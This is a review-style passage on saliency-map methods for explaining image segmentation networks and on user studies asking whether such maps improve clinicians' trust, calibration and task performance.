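A network that outlines a tumour has already marked where it is, so a saliency map that highlights the tumour tells a doctor nothing new. In *Influence based explainability of brain tumors segmentation in multimodal Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, Torda, Ciardiello and colleagues (2024) call saliency maps redundant once the segmentation is known. They would rather show the training images that most influenced the outline. In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) make the milder objection that the maps usually resemble the predicted outline, so they add little when the network has used only the object.

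Networks often use an object's surroundings as well as the object itself, and an outline cannot show that. Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, describe a network that labelled a cow on a road as a horse. Their saliency map highlighted part of the surroundings, and when they removed the surroundings, the network labelled the cow correctly. Dreyer and colleagues found something similar in an object detector, which draws boxes instead of outlines. The detector found a frisbee in a photograph with a dog, but missed the frisbee after they painted the dog out.

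The objection therefore applies more to the person who uses the outline than to the developer. A radiologist can compare an outline with the scan and redraw a bad edge without knowing why the network put it there. A developer needs information about context to judge whether the network will fail on other cows on other roads.

### From many outputs to one score

A classifier produces one score per class, but a segmentation network produces one per class for every pixel. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 scores for each class, and each score could have its own saliency map. Researchers therefore choose a set of output pixels and combine their scores into one number. They may add the scores before softmax, average the probabilities, or measure how much the outline changes when they hide part of the image.

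For the last option they often use the Dice score, which compares two outlines $A$ and $B$:

$$\mathrm{Dice}=\frac{2|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}.$$

If the original outline has 100 pixels and the new one has 80, with 72 in common, the score is 144/180, or 0.8. The comparison is usually with the network's original outline rather than an expert's, so a map can get a high score for preserving a wrong outline.

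The saliency map also depends on which output pixels it explains. In *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation*, Spagnolo, Molchanova and colleagues (2024) studied brain scans with about 42 lesions per patient in the test set. Summing the scores over the whole scan gives a confusing map because it merges the evidence for every lesion and for all the healthy tissue.

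### Seg-Grad-CAM and Seg-XRes-CAM

Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, adapted Grad-CAM by replacing the class score with a sum over a chosen set of pixels $\mathcal M$:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac1Z\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial}{\partial A^k_{uv}}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal M}y^c_{ij}.$$

In this method, called Seg-Grad-CAM, the set can be a single pixel, one object or the whole image, and the other steps stay the same. The method is still influential. *A Cascaded Framework with a Cross-Attention-Guided Mamba-CNN Model for Pre- and Post-Treatment* (2026), a study of brain tumours, uses a 3D version to assess whether the network relies on clinically plausible regions.

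The researcher also has to choose a layer. Vinogradova and colleagues used a U-Net, a common design that shrinks the image to a small grid, called the bottleneck, and then enlarges it again. They found the bottleneck maps more informative than maps from layers near the end, which increasingly resembled the output outline. Talies and colleagues also got uninformative maps from the last layers of their crack-tip network. The choice of layer may therefore explain some of the redundancy that critics complain about.

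However, the bottleneck alone does not determine the outline, because a U-Net also has connections that carry fine detail past it. In *MiSuRe is All You Need to Explain Your Image Segmentation*, Hasany, Mériaudeau and Petitjean (2024) therefore find the usual choice of the bottleneck hard to justify.

In one of the 2020 examples, the map for "sky" highlighted a tree most strongly. Vinogradova and colleagues suggest that trees may be highly informative about where the sky is, but they did not test this by altering the tree. They also acknowledge that a map for one pixel can extend beyond the area that can influence that pixel. Seg-Grad-CAM can therefore highlight things that had no effect on the part of the outline being explained.

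Averaging the gradients causes this problem, as it did in classification. *Seg-XRes-CAM* (Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau, 2023) averages them over small windows instead of the whole grid. Suppose a feature map is a row of four cells, $A=(1,0,0,1)$, with a car at each end, and we want to explain the outline of the left car. The gradients are $(0.8,0,0,0)$, so only the first cell affects that outline.

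| Window | Weights after averaging | Resulting map |
|---|---|---|
| Four cells (Seg-Grad-CAM) | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0, 0, 0.2 |
| Two cells | 0.4, 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0, 0, 0 |
| One cell | 0.8, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0, 0, 0 |

With the widest window, the saliency map shows the right car as warm as the left one, although the right car had no influence. *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation* (2024) proposes the one-cell version for medical images.

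The 2023 evidence for Seg-XRes-CAM was mostly visual. On sample images, its maps looked more like RISE maps than Seg-Grad-CAM's did. A sounder formula also doesn't guarantee a better result in a deletion test. HiResCAM, the classifier equivalent of the one-cell version, did worse than Grad-CAM on the breast MRI classifier.

### How much context does the network need?

Hoyer and colleagues answered the redundancy objection directly by leaving the object out of the map. They keep the object visible, fill everything else with a flat colour, and search for the smallest part of the surroundings that brings the network's confidence back. With $R$ for the object's pixels, $f_c(x)$ for the original output for class $c$, and $x_M$ for the image with only the object and the context $M$ visible, they minimise

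$$\lambda\|M\|_1+\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\max\big(f_c(x)_i-f_c(x_M)_i,\,0\big).$$

The first term penalises a large area of context, and the second penalises lost confidence inside the object. If the object alone is enough to keep the model confident, the map is empty.

A test of the new method used handwritten digits over textured backgrounds, where one digit always came with a particular texture in the upper or lower half. The trained networks outlined that digit less well when the textures were random, so they had learned to use the texture. The new method placed more than 90 per cent of the context's importance in the correct half. Gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients placed about 50 per cent there, no better than guessing.

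In street scenes, bicycles received 22 per cent of the context's importance when the network correctly labelled a rider. When it mistook a rider for a pedestrian, bicycles received 10 per cent and buildings 24 per cent. This helps to explain the error, but it doesn't show whether the bicycle's lower importance came first or followed from some other fault in how the network processed the scene.

MiSuRe, the 2024 method from Hasany and colleagues, asks how much of the whole image the network needs, object included. It works as follows:

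1. Keep only the pixels that the network outlined, and turn the rest black.
2. Run the network again. If the Dice score with the original outline is 0.9 or lower, enlarge the visible region and repeat.
3. Once the score exceeds 0.9, remove as much of the region as possible while trying to keep the outline intact.

The table shows the Dice score that each method's region preserves, followed by the region's size as a multiple of the object's size. A good method has a high score and a low multiple. The TransUNet model includes a transformer.

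| Images and network | MiSuRe | RISE | Seg-Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs, DeepLabV3 | 0.81; 0.22 | 0.88; 9.2 | 0.69; 5.5 |
| Abdominal CT, U-Net | 0.80; 11.4 | 0.94; 319 | 0.43; 254 |
| Abdominal CT, TransUNet | 0.78; 12.6 | 0.92; 300 | 0.10; 89 |

The results for RISE and Seg-Grad-CAM depend on the threshold that turns their maps into regions, and the results here use the lower of two thresholds. Even so, Seg-Grad-CAM did very badly on the transformer, keeping an area 89 times the size of the organ but losing nearly all of the outline.

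Hasany and colleagues conclude that the network needed only part of the object in photographs, mainly its edges, but needed much more than the organ itself in CT scans. They suggest that organs need more context because they look like the tissue around them. The CT figure is plausible, but small organs probably raised the average because they needed relatively more context.

The figure for photographs depends heavily on how fine the mask is. With a coarser mask of 56 by 56 cells, the region grew from 0.22 to 1.97 times the size of the object, while the Dice score fell only from 0.81 to 0.77. The method also hides pixels by turning them black, so a fine mask that follows the object's edge may reveal the outline to the network. Rong and colleagues found the same flaw in ROAR, where the shape of the removed area revealed the answer.

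### One map for each lesion

Spagnolo and colleagues wanted a separate map for each multiple sclerosis lesion, with values they could compare between lesions. They computed a SmoothGrad map for each voxel (a 3D pixel) of a lesion, then combined these maps into one. Averaging them would make the values depend on lesion size. If a scan voxel affects only five nearby output voxels, each with a gradient of 1, the average is 0.5 for a lesion of 10 voxels but 0.05 for a lesion of 100. They therefore took the gradient with the largest absolute value at each scan voxel and kept its sign, which gives 1 for both lesions.

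The median peak value was 2.00 for lesions that the network found, 1.63 for false alarms, 1.20 for lesions it missed, and 0.47 for randomly chosen places without a lesion. The researchers suggest that such values could help flag errors. The medians alone do not show how many true lesions a cut-off would discard along with the false alarms. To use the map for a missed lesion, someone first has to point to its location.

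The most informative result came from changing the scans. The researchers took 178 lesions of average size, blacked out everything around them, and restored the surrounding tissue one step at a time. The network did not detect completely isolated lesions. With about 7 mm of surrounding tissue it detected all 178, and its score stopped rising at 12 to 15 mm. (A single voxel above the threshold counted as detection, so an accurate outline might need more.)

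The example map reached much further, with values dropping to zero only about 44 mm from the lesion. A developer relying on the map alone would have overestimated how much context made a practical difference. However, a lesion surrounded by black looks like nothing in the training data, so the 7 mm may partly reflect how much tissue the image needs to resemble a brain.

### Dividing the credit among organs

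In *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Brioso, Sichili and colleagues (2026) applied the game-theoretic approach to a network that outlines lymph nodes and the spleen for radiotherapy. They divided each CT scan in three ways: into whole organs, regular blocks, and blocks cut along organ borders. They removed a part by giving it the brightness of air.

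KernelSHAP needs many runs of the network. The program reused stored results for parts of the scan that a removal did not affect, which saved 15 to 30 per cent of the computation, but one explanation still took between one and two and a half hours. Sampling may be unnecessary when the parts being removed are whole organs. The scans had about nine organs near the target, which form only 512 subsets, so a program could run the network on every subset and calculate the exact Shapley values in about half the time that the 1,000 sampled runs took.

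The researchers checked the maps by removing parts in order, once starting with the most important and once with the least important. A large gap between the two curves suggests that the ranking is good. These are the gaps, rescaled so that scans and scores are easier to compare:

| What the score measures | Whole organs | Regular blocks | Blocks cut along organs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the original outline (Dice) | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
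| False positives | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.67 |

Regular blocks perform best in the first row, but Brioso and colleagues caution against giving this result much weight. A regular block can contain part of the target, and removing part of the spleen damages the outline of the spleen. A map can therefore do well on this test by highlighting the object itself, so the redundancy objection applies here too.

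In the formula for the second row, a "false positive" is a voxel that the network adds to its original outline when parts of the scan are missing. Because the reference is that original outline rather than an expert's, the score doesn't directly explain the network's mistakes on the intact scan. The results come from only eight scans, and no clinicians assessed the maps.

### A benchmark for faithfulness

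Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, proposed a common test for segmentation maps. Its starting point is $s$, the average probability of the class inside the target region. The program hides the 20 per cent of pixels inside the target that the map ranks highest, filling them with an average value, and measures the new probability $s_{\text{in}}$. It then does the same for the highest-ranked pixels outside the target, which gives $s_{\text{out}}$. The three measures are

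$$\text{target drop}=\frac{s-s_{\text{in}}}{s},\qquad \text{off-target drop}=\frac{s-s_{\text{out}}}{s},\qquad \text{leakage}=\frac{|\text{off-target drop}|}{|\text{target drop}|}.$$

Suppose the network's confidence in a region is 0.90. It falls by half, to 0.45, when the program hides the top pixels inside the region, so the target drop is 0.5. It falls by a tenth, to 0.81, when the program hides the top pixels outside the region, so the off-target drop is 0.1. Leakage is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2.

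Sakib and colleagues compared four methods on two collections of photographs and three networks. Region intervention, which hides each square of a 14-by-14 grid in turn, was the most faithful by these measures. Seg-XRes-CAM was the fastest and most stable, meaning its maps changed least after slight noise, blurring and similar alterations. The researchers' own method, which combines these two, had a larger target drop than Seg-XRes-CAM in all 17 runs but was slower and less stable. Seg-Grad-CAM came first in an insertion test, apparently because its maps are broad.

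Region intervention had a built-in advantage because it computes its map by hiding squares and measuring the fall in $s$, and the benchmark scores that map by hiding pixels and measuring the fall in $s$. Stability alone is also a weak reason to prefer a method, because one that produced the same map for every photograph would be almost perfectly stable.

A more serious problem is that the leakage measure can give a better score to a map that misses the context the network uses. Suppose a network recognises a rider partly by the bicycle. One map correctly ranks the bicycle highest among the pixels outside the rider, and hiding the bicycle lowers the confidence from 0.90 to 0.81. A second map wrongly ranks a patch of sky highest, and hiding the sky leaves the confidence unchanged. If both maps have a target drop of 0.5, the first gets a leakage of 0.2 and the second a perfect 0.

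Taking absolute values also makes the measure count a rise in confidence as a drop. For Seg-XRes-CAM on one of the networks, the average off-target drop was about 2.57. A real fall cannot exceed 1, because a probability cannot go below zero, so hiding the background must have made the network more confident in some photographs.

### When is dependence on context a fault?

A segmentation network can use context well, as when it labels a person a rider because they are on a bicycle, or badly, as when it labels a cow a horse because it is on a road. A saliency map can highlight the context in both cases, so it can't show which kind of dependence a network has. That depends on whether the connection between context and label will hold in the images the network will be used on.

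Training data can hint at which surrounding objects a model relies on. In the photographs that Dreyer and colleagues used, 97 per cent of surfboards appeared with a person, but only 5 per cent of people appeared with a surfboard. Switching off the detector's internal features for people lowered its surfboard scores more than switching off its surfboard features lowered its scores for people. Such a detector might miss a surfboard with no person nearby, such as one on a shop wall.

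A developer can use a saliency map to choose which part of the surrounding context to alter or remove, then check the network's new outline against an expert's. Lee and colleagues did something close to this when they cropped the surroundings from heart scans and found less racial bias in the resulting outlines. In multiple sclerosis, however, surrounding brain tissue is present in every real scan, and a lesion is a bright spot relative to that tissue, so a network that needs 7 mm of it is not obviously at fault.

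### Would surgeons rather see certainty?

A certainty map colours each pixel by the network's certainty in its label, and a certainty score averages these values over a whole structure. Suppose the network labels 100 pixels as an artery, with 98 per cent certainty for 90 of them but only 55 per cent for the other 10, which lie along one edge. The score is a reassuring 93.7 per cent, but the map shows the surgeon that the labels along that edge are much less certain and should be trusted less.

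In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) showed 47 neurosurgeons an image from pituitary surgery with AI outlines and five kinds of additional information. These included scene similarity, a percentage for how closely the image resembles the training data, and nearest neighbours, the two most similar training images. The surgeons rated each display on five questions, and the table gives the average rating and the ratings for two of them.

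| Display | Average of all five | Helps me understand how the AI works | Useful for my goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty map | 4.18 | 4.00 | 3.96 |
| Certainty score | 4.08 | 3.85 | 3.85 |
| Scene similarity | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.70 |
| Nearest neighbours | 3.68 | 3.83 | 3.49 |
| Saliency map | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.38 |

The saliency map had the lowest average, significantly below both certainty displays but not significantly below the other two. It also came last for understanding how the AI works, which saliency maps are supposed to help with. When the surgeons ranked the displays, they did not place the saliency map significantly above the plain outline with no explanation ($p=0.071$).

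One of the five questions was whether the display shows how accurate the prediction is. That favours certainty displays, since a saliency map isn't meant to show accuracy. But without that question, the certainty map still averages about 4.1 and the saliency map about 3.6, and the order of all five displays stays the same.

The bigger limitation is that the researchers drew the colours and made up plausible numbers instead of computing a saliency map or certainty values. Some surgeons complained that the saliency map mostly highlighted obvious structures and not the dangerous areas between them, but since the map was a drawing, the complaint doesn't tell us where a real one would have been brightest. All the surgeons saw the same still image, and the study measured only their preferences, not their decisions.

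A certainty display can show high certainty where the network is wrong. Even when the figure is accurate, it may be hard to act on, and one surgeon asked whether 75 per cent is enough to drill next to the carotid artery. Khan and colleagues also point out that scores based on the network's own probabilities measure how ambiguous an image is to the network, but not how closely it resembles the training images. Methods that assess this resemblance often need several runs per video frame, which currently makes them hard to use during an operation.

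Khan and colleagues report that later simulation studies suggest certainty displays may improve trust calibration and surgical performance. Hardly any comparable evidence exists for saliency maps on segmentations. The studies that introduced Seg-Grad-CAM, Seg-XRes-CAM, MiSuRe and the lesion maps compared maps with one another or with the network's behaviour, and none tested whether a map helped a person find a bad outline.

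## Do saliency maps raise trust, and is the trust deserved?

Researchers use "trust" to mean different things. Some studies, like Khan and colleagues' survey of neurosurgeons, record only opinions, while others record what people do. Stated trust is what people report, usually by rating statements such as "I trust the algorithm" from 1 to 5. Agreement is how often a person's final answer matches the model's. Calibrated trust means relying on a model when it is right and not when it is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) use "appropriate reliance" for much the same thing. They found only 22 studies that measured it objectively. These studies covered AI advice of all kinds, and 20 of them tested novices.

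People's stated trust in an AI is only a rough guide to whether they agree with it. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI, the correlation between stated trust and agreement was 0.425, so trust accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in agreement. People who trusted the AI less also made more use of the underlying evidence, which is a good reaction to a fallible model. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

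Agreement is also hard to interpret, because a radiologist who would have diagnosed pneumonia anyway agrees with the model without relying on it. Researchers therefore often ask for an answer first, then show the model's answer and let the person revise. When the answers are numbers, they can calculate the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final answer}-\text{first answer}}{\text{model's answer}-\text{first answer}}.$$

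Suppose a sonographer estimates from an ultrasound image that a pregnancy is at 200 days, sees the model's estimate of 220 days, and changes the answer to 213. The sonographer has moved 13 days across a 20-day gap, so the weight of advice is 13/20, or 0.65. It would be 0 if the sonographer had ignored the model and 1 if they had adopted its estimate. A high weight is desirable only if the model's estimate was more accurate than the sonographer's first estimate.

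### More trust, worse calibration

Suppose doctors accept 80 per cent of a model's correct outputs and 40 per cent of its wrong ones. When they also see saliency maps, they accept 90 per cent of the correct outputs and 60 per cent of the wrong ones. They agree with the model more often and might well report more trust in it. But the gap between the two rates, which reflects how well they tell correct outputs from wrong ones, has shrunk from 40 points to 30.

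The doctors' overall accuracy may not reveal this. If each scan has two possible labels, a doctor who rejects a wrong output gets the scan right, and a doctor who rejects a correct one gets it wrong. With the same acceptance rates, these are the percentages of scans labelled correctly:

| Model alone | Doctors with the model | Doctors with the model and maps |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 78 | 85 |
| 80 | 76 | 80 |
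| 60 | 72 | 70 |

The maps raise the doctors' accuracy by 10 percentage points on scans where the model is right and lower it by 20 where the model is wrong, so overall accuracy rises whenever the model is right more than two-thirds of the time. With the best model, the doctors make 7 fewer errors per 100 scans when they see the maps. But they would make even fewer errors by accepting every model output, and they have become worse at catching the model's mistakes.

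Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, observed something similar with a different kind of explanation. They asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw written explanations, and some saw the AI's separate assessments based on the photographs and on the specifications. Each addition made people more likely to follow the advice, whether or not it was correct. The written explanations improved accuracy, as expected when most advice is correct. The researchers chose cars for which the AI was no more reliable when its two assessments agreed, but participants who could see this agreement still followed the advice more often.

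### What clinicians report

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical-image models. Attribution methods appeared in 37 of them. The table shows how many studies reported each result when they measured an outcome explicitly:

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
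|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The first three rows mostly record clinicians' opinions. The last row covers automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice that one would otherwise have rejected. Only six studies tested it explicitly, and neither of the two successes used an ordinary saliency map. One showed clinicians similar past cases, and the other gave them evidence for and against a diagnosis. In one of the two studies with a negative result, clinicians followed the AI 86 per cent of the time, although the researchers had deliberately included wrong outputs.

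The evidence on trust is also weaker than 24 out of 33 suggests. Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 studies at high risk of bias, 13 at moderate risk and 8 at low risk. (These numbers add up to 52, so at least one must be slightly off.) The median study had ten clinicians, and the reviewers automatically rated any study with fewer than ten as high risk. Twenty studies had no formal comparison condition. In these studies, clinicians could say that a map increased their trust, but nobody compared them with clinicians who saw the same output without a map.

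In the one study where trust fell, radiologists found the maps for prostate MRI marked the wrong places. Their scepticism about the maps may have been justified, but the poor maps did not prove the model was at fault.

An earlier review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024), had less favourable results. It found ten studies published by March 2023, seven of them on medical images. In five studies, explanations increased clinicians’ trust. They had no significant effect in three and could raise or lower trust in the other two. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias.

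The measures varied so much that these counts are hard to interpret. In one study with a positive result, about 70 per cent of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust, again by their own estimate. One of the studies that found no effect had two physicians, and another measured trust by radiologists' confidence in their readings. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, cautions that unchanged confidence does not imply unchanged trust, since people may rely on a system more or less without a change in confidence.

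None of the ten studies tried to establish how much trust would have been appropriate, although one, an experiment on chemotherapy prescriptions with 41 medical practitioners, came close. The practitioners were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations.

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), a later meta-analysis covering AI in general, combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, which corresponds to about 4 per cent of the variation in trust. Results differed considerably between studies. Given the reported spread, the true correlation in a new study would probably lie between roughly 0 and 0.4. Sixty of the 90 studies relied on surveys and questionnaires, so the result mostly concerns stated trust.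 It also does not establish that explanations caused the trust, since people who already like a system may find it easier to understand.

### What people do when they see a map

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, tested whether people respond to the quality of a saliency map. They recruited 1,058 people online to guess ages from photographs of faces, and randomly assigned them to different displays. All the predictions shown came from the same model, but the maps came from three sources. Some participants saw the model's own Integrated Gradients maps, which mainly highlighted the eyes and the lines on the face. Others saw maps from a second model trained on photographs whose background brightness depended on the person's age, and others saw random blobs near the edges of the picture.

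| Display | Average error in years | Rating of the maps (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | – |
| Photograph and prediction | 8.4 | – |
| Prediction and the model's own map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Prediction and the second model's map | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Prediction and a random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

The model alone had an average error of 8.5 years. Seeing its predictions made people more accurate, but none of the maps significantly changed their accuracy further. Chu and colleagues measured trust as the distance between a person's guess and the model's prediction, and the maps did not significantly change that distance. Another group saw no maps, but the AI was presented to them as a fallible teammate called Pat, with a cartoon picture. Their average error was also 8.0 years.

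Participants often noticed problems with the maps. One described the second model's maps as "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Others saw that the maps were poor but thought the predicted ages sounded right. Ignoring a bad map was reasonable in this task because the predictions were equally good in every group. However, someone who keeps trusting a model when its map highlights the wall would presumably also trust it if it really did use the wall to predict age.

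The experiment does not rule out smaller effects. Its confidence intervals are consistent with the model's own maps bringing guesses about 1.1 years closer to the predictions, and with random maps pushing them about 1.5 years further away. The experiment also measured agreement with the predictions, so even a clear increase in agreement would not have shown that the trust was deserved.

In a randomised experiment published in 2024, 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with suggestions from a supposed AI assistant. The suggestions were right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Some physicians saw local explanations, which were boxes around the relevant parts of the X-ray. The others saw global explanations, which compared the X-ray with a typical example of the suggested diagnosis.

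The researchers measured "simple trust" as agreement per second, so physicians who agreed faster scored higher. Local explanations sped up agreement more than global ones did, by about the same amount whether the advice was right or wrong. When the advice was right, physicians reached the correct diagnosis in 92.8 per cent of cases with local explanations and 85.3 per cent with global ones. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6 and 26.1 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The physicians did not rate either type of explanation as significantly more useful, so they may not have noticed that the type affected their decisions.

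This is good evidence that an explanation can make physicians accept bad advice faster, but it is limited evidence about saliency maps. The advice was simulated, and radiologists had prepared the boxes, which were probably neater than the maps a real network would produce. A box is also quicker to take in than a second X-ray, so physicians may have agreed faster partly because they had less to look at. Every physician saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment could not show whether physicians trust advice with boxes more than advice alone.

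Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, did include that comparison, with a real model. Ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, estimated the length of a pregnancy from 65 ultrasound images, first without AI, then with the model's predictions, and finally with predictions and explanations. The explanations combined heatmaps with similar images from the training data. The table compares the last two stages:

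| Measure | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| Confidence in own estimates (1 to 5) | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Agreement with the model | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | 65.8% | 69.2% |

Only the small rise in confidence was statistically significant, and the explanations did not significantly reduce the clinicians' errors. With ten participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Participants also responded very differently from one another, which the averages don't show. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49 to 98 per cent with the explanations, while another's fell from 97 to 69 per cent.

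Nicolson and colleagues counted reliance as appropriate if a clinician relied on the model when it was more accurate than the clinician, or did not rely on it when it was less accurate. This measure is closer to calibrated trust than agreement is, but it is weak when the model is much more accurate than its users. The model's average error was 9.4 days, compared with 23.5 days for clinicians working without AI. A clinician who copied every prediction without looking at the image would therefore probably score highly for appropriate reliance.

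Some evidence is more favorable. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, another scoping review from 2026, reports that explanations often increased clinicians' trust in highly effective systems and reduced it in error-prone ones. That would help a hospital choose between two products. But the review also found exceptions, and clinicians often could not tell which individual recommendations were wrong. A doctor may therefore correctly judge that a system is good in general and still accept its mistake about a particular patient.

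### Why a good-looking map does not earn trust

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience to rate gradient maps from models trained in three ways: ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an extra step that blurs the network's feature maps. Adversarial training uses images altered to provoke errors and tends to produce cleaner maps. The students rated the statement "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification" from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had produced each map.

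| Training | Average trust rating | Accuracy on clothing images | Accuracy on small photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.02 | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| Adversarial | 3.08 | 79.9% | 80.5% |
| Adversarial with blurring | 3.14 | 80.3% | 80.8% |

The students gave the lowest trust ratings to maps from the most accurate models. The models whose maps they preferred made about twice as many errors on ordinary images but resisted deliberate attacks much better. Adversarial training raised accuracy on attacked clothing images from 9.5 to 67.7 per cent, so a user who expects attacks has a good reason to prefer it. But the students could not have learned from the maps that these models made more errors or resisted attacks better.

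The preferred maps were not much more faithful either. On this version of the ROAD test, where higher is better, the three kinds of model scored 0.22, 0.21 and 0.23 for the clothing images, and 0.20, 0.23 and 0.24 for the photographs. Students often described the maps from ordinary training as noisy and praised the blurred models' maps for their clarity. The students were judging plausibility, which a designer can improve without making the classifier more accurate.

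*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* distinguishes perceived trust from justified trust, and warns that persuasive saliency maps can hide a model's failures. Ratings of a map's appearance cannot separate the two, because whether trust is justified depends on whether the output is likely to be right. A crisp map of a lung looks as convincing with a false alarm as with a correct diagnosis. If a study shows people only correct outputs, or does not record which outputs were wrong, even a large rise in trust does not rule out that doctors would accept every error.

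Averages over right and wrong outputs have the same problem. In the earlier example, the model is right 80 per cent of the time, and doctors who see the maps accept 90 per cent of its correct outputs and 60 per cent of its wrong ones, which is 84 per cent of all outputs. Doctors who accepted every correct output and only 20 per cent of the wrong ones would also accept 84 per cent overall, but they would get 96 scans in 100 right, compared with 80 for the first group. Reporting the acceptance rates for correct and wrong outputs separately would show this difference.

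## Which tasks do saliency maps help people with?

A saliency map could help someone do a task even if it doesn't change their trust in the model. In the 2024 review, Müller set aside trust ratings and collected 68 user studies that measured performance, such as how often people correctly predicted a model's output. At least 61.8 per cent of the studies tested laypeople.

Of the 68 studies, 47 compared people who had maps with people who had none. Among these, 26 (55.3 per cent) reported a benefit, 14 (29.8 per cent) a negative effect and 33 (70.2 per cent) no effect. These percentages are shares of studies, not the chances that a map will have each effect, and they add up to more than 100 because one study can report several results. In one experiment, for example, maps helped people judge whether a model would answer correctly when the model was wrong, but not when it was right, so the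 experiment counts under both "benefit" and "no effect".

The counts also don't measure how much the maps helped. A study in which maps add 20 percentage points to accuracy counts the same as one in which they add 5. A study with many conditions also has more chances to find an effect. If maps had no effect and a study made four independent comparisons, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false positive, it would have about a 19 per cent chance of getting at least one. Only 52.9 per cent of the 68 studies reported any statistical tests on performance, so some of the benefits may be no more than a slightly higher average.

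Müller found a clearer pattern after separating tasks about the model from tasks about the image:

| | Tasks about the model | Tasks about the image |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Predicting its output, finding its faults | Naming a bird, deciding whether a label fits |
| Maps often helped with | Spotting a bias, learning a rule that the model uses successfully | Learning to tell similar categories apart |
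| Maps did not help with | Understanding why the model confuses similar classes | Classifying everyday objects, dog breeds or the age of a face |
| Maps helped more when the model was | Wrong | Right |

The last row has exceptions, but it makes sense. Someone checking a model learns something when the map for a wrong output highlights an odd place, but someone trying to name a bird needs the map to highlight the right evidence, which is less likely if the model has misidentified the bird. The boundary between the columns is blurred, as Müller acknowledges. Asking people whether they accept a label can count as either kind of task.

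### Predicting what a model will do

If people understand a model, they should be able to predict its output on a new image. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* with 64 people who had technical backgrounds. The participants predicted whether a network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, they could study 12 similar ones and the network's results on them, and half of the participants also saw saliency maps for those 12. Nobody saw a map for the photograph they were judging, so that map could not reveal the answer.

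Participants with maps predicted the network's answer correctly 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.1 per cent for the others ($p=0.045$), a difference of less than one photograph out of 14. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, correctly in six and wrongly in four, so a person who always predicted that it would report the animal would have scored 71 per cent. Participants did not know how often the network reported the animal, but they tended to expect it to be right. Across all groups, they correctly predicted 79.4 per cent of its correct detections, 46.9 per cent of its false alarms and 36.7 per cent of its misses.

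The maps had a larger effect on what people noticed. When participants listed what the network responded to, 83.9 per cent of the features named by those with maps were on or near the animal, such as legs or ears, compared with 54.6 per cent for those without maps. People without maps mentioned the background and colour more often. The maps improved people's understanding only if the network relies on features such as legs and ears, because if it relies on contrast, they drew attention away from the cause.

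Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a much larger experiment, with 1,150 people recruited online. Participants first studied images with a model's outputs and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then had to predict the model's outputs for new images without seeing maps. Each person saw only one kind of map or none. This avoids a weakness of the 2016 husky experiment, in which every student saw the maps second. One control group saw maps that highlighted whatever stood out in the picture and were computed without using the model.

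Each of the three tasks used a different model. The first model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. The second correctly distinguished two kinds of leaf that look alike to a non-expert. The third often confused two similar classes of ImageNet photographs, and half of its outputs in the experiment were wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged here over three sessions. Guessing would give 50%.

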